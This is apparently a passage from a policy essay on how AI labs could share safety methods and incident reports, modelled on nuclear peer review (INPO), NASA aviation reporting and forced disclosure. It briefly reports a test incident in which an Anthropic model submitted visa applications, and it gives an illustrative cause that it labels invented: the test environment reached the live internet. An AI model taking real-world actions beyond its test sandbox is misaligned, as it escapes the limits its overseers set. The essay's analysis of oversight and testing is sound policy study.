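Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its main tool is a visit to each plant, roughly every two years, by a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The visitors spend about two weeks watching people work, asking questions and comparing what they see with good practice elsewhere. They can notice habits that the plant's own staff take for granted, and they can take good ideas home. These visits are much closer to the ones that helped Collins's laser builders than to an exchange of documents.

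In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees studied how INPO gained its influence. Several conditions helped:

- **A shared fate.** Executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry, so a badly run plant was a danger to all of them.
- **Limited competition.** Most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost few customers by helping one another.
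- **Privacy with peer pressure.** INPO kept its reports from the public, which made it easier for staff to speak openly, but chief executives heard how their plants compared with others.
- **Consequences.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant, and the industry's mutual insurer took INPO's ratings into account when it set premiums.

The last condition mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had changed too little. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO's president sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Criticism from peers had much more effect once the regulator's shutdown had made ignoring it expensive.

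American nuclear plants became more reliable after INPO's creation, but regulation also became stricter, so it is hard to say how much peer review helped. Expert visitors can also miss things. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the problem in time.

AI labs only partly meet these conditions. The public reaction to the Hugging Face breach suggests that one lab's failure can hurt the others, which may give them some sense of a shared fate. But they compete directly for customers and staff, and the White House accord isn't backed by a regulator that can stop an unsafe lab from operating. The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that companies'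 fear of revealing secrets to competitors could make it harder to establish. AI labs would probably have the same fear.

Labs could start with visits that reveal little about their models. For example, staff from two labs could watch a third lab investigate a simulated incident, from the first alarm to the decision whether to shut the model down. They would see who has the authority to act and whether they use it, which a published framework can't show.

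### Passing on the cause of an incident

The failure to pass on the Davis-Besse warning shows why labs need to share incidents as well as methods. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't judge how much useful detail the members provide.

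The US government has also begun to ask for reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, says that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. By mid-October the task force was telling labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But such reports help other labs only if officials pass on the cause, for example that a test environment let the model reach the live internet when it should have reached only a copy. (This explanation is invented.)

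Labs will report less if they expect punishment for every report. American aviation deals with this by having pilots and other staff send reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and the regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. A similar system for AI would have more trouble disguising its sources, because there are thousands of pilots but only a dozen or so large labs. It could work better for deployers, or for near misses that several labs have had.

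### When the law makes a method public

Forced disclosure can spread know-how even when rivals are unwilling to share it. In *Learning by Viewing*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues studied what happened when a law made shale gas companies reveal the chemicals they used in their wells. The companies had argued that disclosure would expose valuable trade secrets. The researchers had complete data on the chemicals used before the law took effect and knew when information about thousands of later wells became available, so they could see whether companies changed their methods in response.

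The companies' choices of chemicals became more alike in a way that suggested imitation. Those that chose carefully whom to copy got more gas from their wells. But the most productive companies, whose innovations others copied most often, began to innovate less. Fetter and colleagues conclude that disclosure may involve a long-run trade-off between spreading good methods and rewarding people for inventing them.

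The trade-off is probably weaker for practices that labs do not sell, such as tests for deception. A lab may even gain from sharing them if that makes rivals less likely to cause an accident that damages the whole industry. But if a lab had to give away its results, it might invest less in research on safety methods that also make a model more useful, such as ways of reducing false statements.

The benefits may be smaller too. The gas companies already knew how to drill, so a list of ingredients supplied much of what they lacked. They could also see which wells produced the most gas, so they could choose whom to copy. A law that forced labs to publish their test scenarios would not teach other labs how to interpret the results, and those labs would have no measure like gas output for judging whose test was best. Disclosure is therefore most promising for methods that a competent outsider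 could use from the documents alone.

### Competition law, leaks and shared mistakes

Rivals that work closely together may break competition law, which forbids them from agreeing to fix prices or, in many cases, to hold back products. Labs can compare notes on how to read a transcript without doing either, but agreeing that nobody will release a model until everyone has passed a certain test is riskier, because it could limit what customers can buy.

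OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the three labs needed no exemption to cooperate on safety, and cited the airlines as a precedent. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies to share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The bill had become part of an annual defence bill, but as of mid-September no AI proposal looked likely to pass before the end of the year. Even if the bill passed, an exemption for sharing information might not cover an agreement to delay a release.

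Standards can also harm competition in a way that an exemption for information wouldn't solve. If the largest labs write the rules and choose who may audit them, they could favour methods they already use and smaller labs can't afford. Open consultation and seats for smaller developers, deployers and independent researchers would reduce that risk.

Another objection is that sharing safety know-how can spread dangerous or commercially valuable knowledge. Techniques for getting a model's best performance in a hacking test, for example, could help a rival improve its products or help a criminal cause harm. Auditors who hold several labs' secrets would also be an attractive target for thieves.

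This is a good reason to share different things with different people. Cyber security already does this by making general advice public while sending details of an unrepaired weakness to a small group that can fix it. A lab could likewise publish how it organises incident reviews and show its most sensitive tests only to vetted evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors could examine the most sensitive material only on a lab's premises, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. However, people who see only a summary learn less about how to do the work.

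Successful sharing could also leave every lab with the same blind spot. Suppose twelve labs each have their own test for deception, and each test has an independent 20% chance of missing a new kind. On average 2.4 labs will miss it, but almost certainly not all of them, so a lab that catches it can warn the others. Now suppose they all adopt a better test, with only a 5% chance of missing it. The average falls to 0.6 labs, but there is a 5% chance that every lab misses it and none can warn the others.

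These figures probably exaggerate how much protection the labs have now. The labs already share tools, staff and published research, so their tests are unlikely to fail independently. Still, a standards body would be wiser to specify what a test must be able to detect than to require one particular test. Labs could also check a sample of their results with a second method.

A standards body could check whether the methods work by giving every lab the same models with planted faults. If a lab's method misses one fault in five, testing it on ten such models would reveal at least one miss 89% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. Planted faults might be easier to find than real ones, so a perfect score would not prove a method was reliable. But a lab that had copied a test without the know-how could at least discover that its copy did not work, as the laser builders could when their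 lasers failed to fire.
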